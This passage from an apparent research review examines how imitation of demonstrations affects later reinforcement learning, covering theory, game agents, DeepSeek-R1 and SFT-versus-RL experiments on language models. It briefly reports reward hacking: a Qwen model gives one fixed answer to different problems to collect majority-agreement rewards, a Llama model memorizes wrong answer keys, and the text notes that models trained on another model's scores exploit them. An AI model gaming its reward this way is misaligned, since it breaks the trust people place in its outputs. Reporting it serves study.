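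The theorem assumes that training can start from situations the designer chooses and that some procedure can find nearly the best available change to the policy. It also gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so a large D allows failure but doesn't prove that it will happen. Kakade and Langford show that failure can happen in a second calculation, where a learner moves between two situations and at first spends 80% of its time in one and 20% in the other. As it improves its choices in the common situation, it stays there longer and has fewer chances to improve in the rare one. The share of time in the rare situation drops as low as one part in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a very long time. The calculation follows the exact gradient, so sampling error doesn't cause the plateau. The learner may still find a good policy eventually, in which case the human-like habit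 only delays learning, but the delay can be longer than anyone is able to train.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that methods following the plain gradient can't avoid this dependence on D, even with exact gradients. For one such method, they show that the number of updates grows at most with the square of D. They also show that the natural policy gradient avoids the dependence by rescaling each update so that the policy changes as fast in rare situations as in common ones. This method comes within ε of the best policy in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, whatever D is.

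That result also assumes exact gradients, which means the learner knows the value of actions even in situations it almost never reaches. A real learner has to estimate those values from experience. When Agarwal and colleagues allow for a model that can only approximate the values, D reappears as a multiplier on the approximation error. The learner still has to visit rare situations, even if a better update rule helps it use what it knows about them.

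Human records can reduce the mismatch. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing the starting situations based on prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go, and Salimans and Chen later did this with positions from a recorded game. In the invented task, starting at human step 15 would let random play find the late branch once in 1,024 tries. But the records contain no situations along the five-step route, so D is still infinite for that route if the learner starts only from recorded situations. The finer form of the bound, which counts the situations the learner reaches, is finite but very large.

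### Coverage and the cost of finding good answers

For language models, theorists usually measure the probability of a whole answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as

C = max over x and y of π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the policy with the highest reward after subtracting an anchor penalty. C is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the starting model before a very good one turned up by chance.

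Foster and colleagues distinguish how many answers need a reward from how many the model has to generate. A standard method draws answers from its current policy and obtains a reward for each, and researchers had already proved that it can need about C rewards. Methods that seek out informative answers can manage with far fewer, and that number doesn't depend on C. But Foster and colleagues prove that these methods can still have to generate many answers. In the worst case, any algorithm must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate on the order of C answers, up to a limit set by the strength of the penalty.

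Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of rewards small.

1. It draws many answers from the starting model and requests rewards only for pairs that differ in ways the pairs already scored don't cover.
2. It fits a model of the reward to those scores.
3. It draws more answers from the starting model, keeps those with high predicted rewards more often, obtains rewards for some of them and refits the reward model.

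This suits tasks where generating an answer takes far fewer resources than checking it. Poor coverage then adds computing time without requiring many more rewards.

The proofs assume a simple kind of policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential function of a weighted sum of fixed features. This resembles training only the last layer of a neural network. They also assume that the best policy has this form and that the algorithm can only draw samples from the model. RL that trains the whole network also changes the features, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply to every method in use.

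Exploring one step at a time can reduce the number of tries a learner needs. Under a further assumption about the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single steps. In the invented task, the 0.9 imitator completes the five-step route once in 7,700 tries, but its least likely step has a probability of 1 in 30. A learner that can return to a promising point and vary one step could avoid having to get every unlikely step right in the same try.

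The anchor penalty in the definition of π\* makes narrow imitation a lasting limit for as long as the penalty applies. As in Diplomacy, the best penalized policy weights each starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the five-step route gives a reward of 1, the human route gives 0.5 and β = 0.1. Under the best penalized policy, a learner that started as the 0.9 imitator would take the five-step route in 13% of tries. One that started as the 0.999 imitator would take it in only 0.02%, even after unlimited training with perfect exploration. Without the penalty, both learners would do best by always taking the better route once they had found it.

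### Why closer imitation can be worse preparation

Developers usually judge imitation by its loss, which measures how well the model predicts the recorded behavior on average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where y is an answer drawn from the source distribution π and π̂ is the trained model. It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely.

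Suppose one model gives every source answer half the probability it should have, so its excess loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A second model matches the source on 95% of answers but makes the other 5% a thousand times too unlikely, so its excess loss is about 0.35. At N = 100, the second model misses that 5%, while the first misses none of the answers. If the best answers are in that 5%, the second model is the worse starting point, despite its lower loss.

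In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's coverage sometimes got worse during training even as its loss kept improving. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of Best-of-N, a method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Current RL methods can fail when coverage is poor, but Chen and colleagues write that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unclear.

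Their main theorem is fairly favorable to imitation. When a model learns to predict its data, its coverage improves faster than one would expect from its loss, and the guarantee needn't get worse as answers get longer. However, the theorem assumes that the data already contain good answers with reasonable probability and that some model of the chosen type can match the data. It supports the view that imitation passes on the range of what the demonstrators do, but it gives no guarantee about the five-step route, which none of them takes.

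Developers often save several versions of a model during training and choose the one with the lowest loss as their starting model. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between all the versions. For each version and each rival, the procedure counts the records to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. It then selects the version whose highest count is lowest. In their experiment, this picked versions that did better at Best-of-N than the one with the lowest loss.

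*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) changes the imitation step to prepare a policy for RL. The aim is demonstrator action coverage, meaning the policy keeps a reasonable share of the probability the demonstrator gave to each action. The paper shows that without such coverage, in some cases, a learner can't match the demonstrator after RL, let alone surpass it. When the policy keeps only a small share for an action, RL may need a great many attempts just to see that action.

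The method accounts for uncertainty about what the demonstrator would have done. Suppose a demonstrator faces the same situation three times and chooses the same one of four possible actions each time. Ordinary imitation can give that action a probability of 100%, because that fits the records best. The method instead averages over all possible mixtures of the four actions, weighting each by how plausible it is given the records. If all mixtures seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chosen action gets 57% and each of the others 14%. After 300 identical choices, the chosen action gets 99%. The policy therefore still tries other actions where it has few demonstrations, and copies the demonstrator more closely as the evidence grows.

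This protects against narrowness caused by too few records. It helps less with habits that people share, because thousands of records of the same choice make the policy narrow again. A learner still needs another source of exploration to find something that no demonstrator does.

### Skills that RL erases before it can use them

A learner can also leave its human examples behind too soon. Baker and colleagues suspected this in Minecraft, where the learner without an anchor penalty never got to use its later skills. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) measures how such skills disappear.

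In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. Its starting policy could do the last two tasks but not the first two. While RL trained it to hammer, the weights changed and the later skills deteriorated, although the reward didn't encourage this. The learner couldn't practice those skills because it couldn't yet reach the tasks that needed them. Once it could, it relearned them slowly and reached a different solution. Overall, it performed almost the same as a learner that started from scratch.

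Wołczyk and colleagues then kept examples of the starting policy's actions in the later tasks and penalized the learner for departing from them. With this rehearsal, it completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. In Montezuma's Revenge, they began with a policy that had learned only the rooms from Room 7 onward. With ordinary RL, the learner took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7. By then it had lost much of its skill there, which it never fully regained. With rehearsal, it kept the skill and achieved a better final result.

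Their largest test used NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels change every time. The starting policy had imitated 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a bot with handwritten rules, rather than human play. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely got past the first level. Ordinary RL made it worse, and it didn't recover. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting policy, much like AlphaStar's anchor penalty, helped the learner surpass that policy and score over 10,000.

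The best way to preserve the starting policy's skills depends on where that policy performs well. The anchor penalty worked best in NetHack, where the policy was fairly good everywhere. It failed in the other two tasks because it applied everywhere, including the early stages, where the policy had nothing useful to preserve. Rehearsal protected only the later skills and left the learner free to change the early ones. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that either method can block improvement if the starting policy is poor. They didn't test models with more than a billion parameters.

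It is also hard to know in advance which habits to keep. NetHack has an optional puzzle level, Sokoban, that brings no immediate reward but provides equipment that matters much later. A learner trained with ordinary RL turned to quicker ways of scoring and forgot how to solve the puzzle. The same process would usefully erase a human habit that wastes time, but the short-term reward doesn't distinguish such a habit from one that helps later. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests holding learners closer to the demonstrations when the reward gives them little guidance, since its warm start seemed to help only in that case. With little guidance from the reward, the warm start cut the share of episodes that ended with a peg in the goal from 34% to 13%, though with only five runs of each kind the drop could be due to chance.

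Skills can also disappear at the start of RL if the policy is updated using inaccurate estimates of future reward. Many methods train a second network to make these estimates, which may still be inaccurate after imitation has produced a skilled policy. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), a study of scheduling power plants, cites repeated findings that RL can erode the initial policy before the estimates become reliable.

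A related problem appears in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network trained to distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that in several earlier studies, imitation-trained policies deteriorated quickly at the start of this training and lost most of their advantage. The paper's remedy is to pretrain the reward network as well. When a learner that starts from an imitation-trained policy does poorly, the cause may therefore be an untrained reward network rather than the human examples.

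### Networks that learn less well after earlier training

A network's early training might also leave it less able to learn from later data, even if the learner finds better behavior and forgets nothing useful. The clearest evidence comes from image classification. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a labeled image set and then on the whole set. They compared these with networks of the same design trained on the whole set from random weights. Both kinds classified their training images equally well, but the networks trained first on half the set did worse on new images.

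| Image set, with an 18-layer network | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |

In this properly matched comparison, the head start lowered final performance in two of the three cases. The early data were a random half of the same images, so they weren't biased or of poor quality, yet even a few passes through them did harm. Ash and Adams found training settings that closed the gap, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as new ones and seemed to have lost what they first learned.

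They also found a cheap remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before the new training begins, it changes each weight θ to

λθ + a small random number

with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.6, the network did as well on new images as one trained from scratch and trained much faster. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but largely preserves its choices, so old and new examples have a more equal influence on what it learns next.

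The harm also depended on the amount of new data. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one set of images and then on a different one, the earlier training often helped if the second set was small. With more new images, starting from scratch was frequently better. If the same holds for RL, starting from human examples would become less useful and more likely to do harm as the amount of practice grows. But an image classifier receives the same new data whatever it has learned, while an RL learner's policy determines what data it gets. A warm start may therefore be essential for reaching any reward in RL, even if it would slightly harm a classifier.

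Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in RL itself. They had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, trained its networks on those points 100,000 times, and then continued with normal RL. The robot had still not recovered after nearly a million new data points.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues made a learner fail by updating it nine times per step. They then gave its recorded experience to a learner with new random weights, which quickly learned to run well. The failed learner had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

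To fix this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the recorded experience. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers quickly. On a set of simulated movement tasks, the average score over the middle half of the results rose from 501 to 656 for one RL method and from 569 to 762 for another. Resets helped little on tasks the learner already handled well, and deleting the recorded experience at each reset made results much worse.

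The early data in these experiments came from the learners themselves, not from people, but the remedy suggests a way to use human examples without keeping every habit they create. A developer could store the demonstrations in memory, as Hester and colleagues did, and reset part of the network after the first stage of RL. The demonstrations would still be available for training after the reset.

Hester and colleagues' results also show that heavy training on a few human examples needn't do lasting harm. In Road Runner, their learner made about 135 updates per recorded action before it began to play, compared with 1,000 per data point in the robot experiment. It still ended up performing about as well as the learner that had no demonstrations.

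## Evidence from language models trained to reason

Developers of language models have combined imitation and RL in many ways, with and without worked solutions, so these models offer a lot of evidence about how imitation affects RL. Unlike most of the game-playing programs, language models have already imitated an enormous amount of human text before any RL begins.

### The usual recipe

A model that reasons usually goes through three stages of training.

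1. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of general text. The result is called a base model.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it imitates worked solutions, which contain a problem, some reasoning and an answer.
3. In RL, it writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a widely used method for the third stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and answer i receives the score

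A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Developers therefore choose problems that the model sometimes solves. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, kept only problems that a model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts. They left their smallest models out of one set of graph puzzles because those models never solved any, and so lacked the coverage that reinforcement learning needs.

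Some models skip the second stage, SFT. One is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. AlphaGo Zero, despite the similar name, started with random weights. Guo and colleagues say that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions that RL could reinforce. Comparing such a model with one that had SFT therefore compares two amounts of imitation.

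In most of the experiments below, a stronger language model, rather than a person, wrote the worked solutions. Even the training data for DeepSeek's base model included some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. These experiments are therefore good tests of whether copying fixed solutions helps later RL, but they provide less evidence about the effect of specifically human habits.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

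Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model's exploration. They point out that written solutions often leave out steps such as checking the work or reconsidering an approach. A model that copies such solutions may learn to present answers without learning how to find them.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. It trained for 10,400 steps, writing about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. During training, it also suddenly began to use the word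 "wait" far more often.

The team used a very weak anchor penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes but, unlike AlphaStar's, did not tie the model permanently to its starting point.

The resulting model was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within the same solution, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. To fix this, the team trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

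1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions from the model produced by the second stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. RL on both checkable problems and general requests, with other models scoring helpfulness and safety.

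The table shows how the scores changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
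| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its second stage, since both had been through one long round of RL on reasoning. R1-Zero did better in mathematics and science, while the second-stage R1 did better in programming and following instructions. Even the final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond.

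The mathematics and science results give some support to the relative cap, the claim that starting from demonstrations leaves a learner weaker in the end. But two other differences between the runs could each account for part of the gap. Guo and colleagues found that the reward for staying in one language slightly reduced performance. Late in training, they also doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens, and its performance jumped at that point. R1's first round of RL kept the shorter limit.

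To make the examples for R1's first stage, the team had R1-Zero write many solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, tidy them up. So these weren't ordinary human solutions either. As with Go-Explore in Atari, the solutions were found by trial and error and then taught by imitation. The small SFT stage mainly taught R1 to present its reasoning in a form people could follow.

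The approach also depended on fast, reliable checking. For tasks where no rule could check the answer, the team used human-annotated examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer on another model's scores can learn to exploit them. In software engineering, tests took so long to run that the team did little RL, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3.

### Two experiments with opposite results

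Other teams have tested the effect of SFT more directly by running RL on the same model with and without SFT beforehand. Two of these experiments had opposite results.

*VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos, and *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained one to find obscure facts by searching the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of video understanding (first three rows) and web research (remaining rows).

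| Test | Original model | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 66.0 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 61.7 |
| MVBench | 67.1 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 64.3 |
| VideoMMMU | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| BrowseComp | 1.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| Xbench-DS | 20.0 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 35.3 |

In the video experiment, SFT made the model worse and RL did not repair the damage. After both stages, the model scored below the original on all three tests. Liu and colleagues blame low-quality reasoning in the examples, which they say distorted the behavior of an already good model. This is plausible, but they didn't test better examples, so we can't tell whether the problem was the poor examples or SFT in general.

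In web research, the original model answered only 1% of the questions in BrowseComp, which require a long series of searches. The team fine-tuned it on 14,000 examples generated by OpenAI's o3 model. After RL, the fine-tuned model averaged 33.5 searches and page visits per BrowseComp question, compared with 9.7 for the model trained with RL alone. The model without SFT often repeated the same search, while the fine-tuned model learned to try different ones.

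These figures come from a test of the method's parts. The finished InfoAgent scored 15.3% on BrowseComp, while WebSailor-72B, a much larger web agent, scored 12.0%. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) also uses a supervised stage before RL.

InfoAgent's comparison probably exaggerates the need for SFT. Its RL problems were chosen because the fine-tuned model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. Many would have been too hard for the original model, leaving it few successes to learn from. It might have learned more if it had started with easier problems. SFT also mattered much less on Xbench-DS, where RL alone did better than SFT alone and came within two points of SFT and RL combined.

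The two results fit the argument about early successes. Demonstrations can help a model that almost never succeeds get its first successes. If the model already succeeds often, it has little to gain from someone else's solutions, and copying them can make it lose useful behaviors.

### What the examples teach

The kind of example used in SFT can matter more than whether there is an SFT stage. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems using a tool that runs code. They compared several starting points for RL, including two versions of the model trained on existing sets of examples, in which most solutions used the tool only once or twice. After RL, these two versions did no better than one that had skipped SFT. They tended to reason almost entirely in words and use code only for a quick check at the end.

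The team then had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, write 45,000 solutions, and compared four ways of using them:

| Examples used for SFT | Number of examples | Rank after RL |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 uses of the tool | 4,000 | 1 |
| All examples | 45,000 | 2 |
| At most 5 uses | 37,000 | 3 |
| At most 1 use | 22,000 | 4 |

The smallest set gave the best result, and models that started from it kept their choices more varied during RL. InfoAgent reports a similar effect before RL. A model trained to copy solutions with at least ten searches or page visits answered 7.1% of BrowseComp questions, while one trained to copy shorter solutions answered 2.8%.

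The original ASTER model scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 without tools, then 54.6% after SFT and 85.0% after RL. A developer who chose the starting point for RL by its immediate accuracy would have rejected the one that led to the best result. Chen and colleagues' work on coverage gives a reason to expect this, since a starting model can make more mistakes on average and still assign more probability to the behavior that RL needs.

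Examples can also teach a model too much about particular tasks. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. They ran 300 steps of RL from three starting points: the original model, a version that had copied a stronger model's successful conversations, and a version that had learned from the stronger model's criticism. To provide this criticism, the stronger model explained each mistake the small model made in its own attempts and supplied a better action.

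The model that had copied the stronger model earned higher rewards during RL than the original model, but the two did about equally well on new tasks. The model that had learned from criticism scored about 5 percentage points higher than both and reached the original model's best result after about 60 steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that copying had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then strengthened. They tested only one small model in this way, so the result may not hold more widely.

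Other experiments in the same paper show that copying a stronger model can lower performance even without RL. In a simulated online shop, three small models originally bought the right item between 24% and 43% of the time. After they copied the stronger model's purchases, their success fell to between 15% and 19%, although the stronger model succeeded 53% of the time. They had learned to keep searching but not when to stop and buy. Training on criticism of their own attempts raised success to between 59% and 65%. But the critic had access to the correct actions and the grading criteria, so part of the benefit came from that extra information. In the customer-service tasks, removing that access lowered success by an average of 7.5 points.

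### How much to imitate

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, varied the amount of SFT. They divided 7,500 competition problems into two parts, trained a four-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's solutions to one part, and ran RL on the other. Using 30% of the problems for SFT worked best, and larger shares did progressively worse. The team suggests that too much copying reduces exploration.

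However, problems used for SFT were not available for RL. RL had 5,250 problems when SFT used 30% of them, but only 750 when SFT used 90%. The decline could therefore come from having fewer problems to practice on. A clearer test would keep the number of RL problems fixed while changing the number of SFT examples.

Even the run without SFT learned from the stronger model, because the reward depended partly on following its reasoning. The reward for a properly formatted answer was

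R = R_correct + 0.5 · 2L / (S + T)

S is the number of steps found in the learner's solution, T is the number found in the stronger model's, and L is the largest number of steps they share in the same order. If each solution has three steps and they share the first two, the second part of the reward is 0.5 × 4/6, or about 0.33. AlphaStar's extra reward for following human build orders worked similarly.

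In a separate test with a different model, too strong a reward for following the other model canceled the benefit. A weight of 0.5 raised accuracy on 500 problems from 28.4% to 30.6%, but a weight of 1 left it at 28.4%. The difference is 11 problems, so this is only weak evidence about the best weight.

### When rewards are scarce or unreliable

All of these experiments gave the model many problems and mostly reliable rewards. Rahman and colleagues studied what happens without those advantages. They tested three kinds of weak supervision:

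- With scarce data, the model practiced on as few as eight problems, over and over.
- With noisy rewards, some of the answer keys were wrong. The team replaced the right answer with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often.
- With no answer key, the model had to supply its own reward. In one version, an answer earned a reward if it agreed with the majority of the model's 16 answers.

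The team compared two families of models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The Qwen models' pretraining data included far more mathematics, with an extra trillion tokens of it for one of the models.

After RL on eight math problems, this specialized Qwen model gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard test, about as much as it gained from 2,048 problems. Its training reward rose for about 300 steps. Llama's reward peaked after 55 steps, and its test score rose by only 10.8 points. In math and science, the Qwen models still improved when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, while Llama did worse once half were wrong.

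Llama earned high rewards, but little of what it learned transferred beyond the training problems. It also learned to match wrong answer keys almost as quickly as right ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers.

Rewards based on majority agreement failed for most models. After 846 steps, one Qwen model had learned to give the same final answer to different problems, and it received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. On a problem about how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel.

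Llama failed even though its solutions were more varied than Qwen's. The models differed in what the team calls faithfulness, which means that the reasoning supports the final answer. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't justify them. Variety predicted success only when the team counted just the faithful solutions. A good starting point therefore has to do more than give some probability to the right answer, because if the model reaches that answer by bad reasoning, RL strengthens the bad reasoning too.

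The team then tried to make a Llama model with three billion parameters learn better from weak rewards. They gave some versions of the base model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then applied SFT to every version using the same 43,500 problems, training some to copy full reasoning and others to copy only the final solution. They also tested Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version. The table shows how much each version improved during RL.

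| Starting model | Eight problems | Majority agreement | 70% wrong answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | None | None |
| Base, SFT on solutions only | None | None | None |
| Base, SFT on reasoning | Modest | Modest | None |
| Extra mathematics, SFT on solutions only | None | None | Modest |
| Extra mathematics, SFT on reasoning | Large | Large | Large |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning made the model's own reasoning more faithful, and its reward kept rising for longer during reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining strengthened this effect but couldn't replace SFT. When most of the reference answers were wrong, SFT on reasoning helped only if the model had also had the extra pretraining.

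Rahman and colleagues conclude that SFT on reasoning is necessary for learning from weak supervision. Their experiment supports this for one small Llama model in mathematics. The Qwen models learned from eight problems without it, so suitable pretraining can evidently replace it. The experiment didn't include the base Llama model without SFT, because that model didn't reliably follow the required answer format. It therefore shows that SFT on reasoning worked much better than SFT on solutions alone, but not how either compares with no SFT.

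Still, the result bears on any task where rewards are hard to get. With millions of reliable rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn to reason without SFT. When a weak starting model had only eight problems or mostly wrong answer keys, it used the rewards to memorize, and good examples changed what it learned from those rewards. The team advises developers with scarce or unreliable rewards to use computing power to improve the starting model instead of running more RL.

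### Whether RL adds abilities

These findings raise the question of whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If RL can only select among solutions that the base model would already produce, then the human text that model learned from limits what RL can achieve.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

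pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the base model would have a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model would still solve only one.

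In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with RL to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods they tested mostly made the model favor solutions it could already produce. By contrast, they found that training a model to copy a stronger one could extend what it was able to solve.

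Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They ran RL for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and periodically replaced the reference model for the anchor penalty. Their model solved some problems that its starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the long RL run followed a long warm start.

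The two findings can both be right. Yue and colleagues studied models after a particular amount of RL, while the ProRL team trained for longer and on more varied tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which used artificial tasks to control what a model had learned beforehand, offers a result that could reconcile them. RL extended the range of problems the model could solve when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what it could reliably solve.

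Rahman and colleagues also partly disagree with Yue and colleagues. In most of their tests, RL on eight problems improved results both with a single attempt and with up to 16. The specialized Qwen model gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7 with 16. But 16 attempts may be too few to show the pattern Yue and colleagues found, since a base model can need many more before it overtakes the trained one.

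Part of the dispute comes from the meaning of "existing ability". Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time, so it completes the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises accuracy to 99% per step, the model succeeds 61% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it solved the problem too rarely to be useful. RL would almost certainly appear to have added a new ability if the base model were tested with 256 attempts, but not if it were tested with a million.

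A very large number of attempts also makes lucky guesses more likely, especially when the answer is a small whole number. A base model can therefore appear able to solve problems it has no valid method for. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer reduces this error.

### Mathematics beyond the human record

By late 2026, language models had helped to solve problems that no person had solved. As in Go, starting from human examples had not limited these systems to human level. This also makes the strongest version of the "sharpening" view less important in practice. Even if reinforcement learning can only find solutions to which the base model already gave some tiny probability, those can include solutions that no person had found.

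The results don't test the relative cap, because no comparable system has learned mathematics without human work. Such a system might start with random weights, the rules of logic and a program that checks proofs. It would have to discover which definitions are useful and which theorems are worth proving. It could become stronger than today's models, or it could use all its computing power proving uninteresting theorems. Mathematics is now roughly where Go was after AlphaGo Master beat the best professionals and before AlphaGo Zero appeared.

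## Experiments that train models to judge research ideas

Research outcomes take time, so teams that train models to judge ideas rely on records of past research. Some use experts' verdicts, such as peer reviews. Others use citations, which show a paper's influence on later work, or measurements of how well a method performed. Only the experts' verdicts are demonstrations of research judgment. A model trained on citations or measured performance learns from outcomes, even when the training method is supervised.

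In most of these experiments, a model compares two ideas and chooses which did better. Language models often favor whichever idea comes first, so several teams ask each question in both orders and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Under this rule, a model that guesses randomly each time scores 25% on average, one that always chooses the first idea scores 0%, and one that guesses randomly but keeps the same idea in both orders averages 50%.

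### Learning from experts' verdicts

*PaperCritic* (2026) describes a model that reviews papers for soundness. The model first learns to imitate human reviews through SFT and then trains with RL. In one version of the RL stage, another language model compares each generated review with points that human reviewers made about the same paper. The review receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Every RL run starts from the imitation-trained model, so the experiment compares different rewards but doesn't test whether the imitation stage helped.

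*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains models to judge research ideas, using where papers appeared and how prestigious those journals were as the measure of quality. Leading models that received only written criteria scored close to chance and predicted favorable outcomes too often.

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, combined verdicts with other signals. Their model gives each research proposal a score. It learned from 19,670 pairs of proposals, of which 8,697 came from conference decisions and reviews and 5,487 from citations. The other 5,486 were synthetic pairs, most with a winner chosen by an automatic rule or another model. For example, the team had a language model make one version of an idea less feasible and labeled that version the loser. For each pair, training minimizes

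−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where r⁺ is the score of the preferred idea and r⁻ the score of the other. A lead of 1 point means the model gives the preferred idea a 73% chance of being better, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

To keep the model from seeing the answers, the team trained it on older papers and tested it on newer ones. A language model also rewrote each paper as a proposal without its results. It removed telltale names, such as the name of a new method, from all the test proposals and about half of the training proposals. The trained model agreed with conference decisions on 67.8% of pairs and with citations on 72.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of 23 other evaluators reached 62.8% and 60.6%.

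These references are imperfect. When people judged 200 samples by the idea alone, their top choice matched the paper's outcome 84.5% of the time, so a judge who shared their opinions exactly would score only about 85%.

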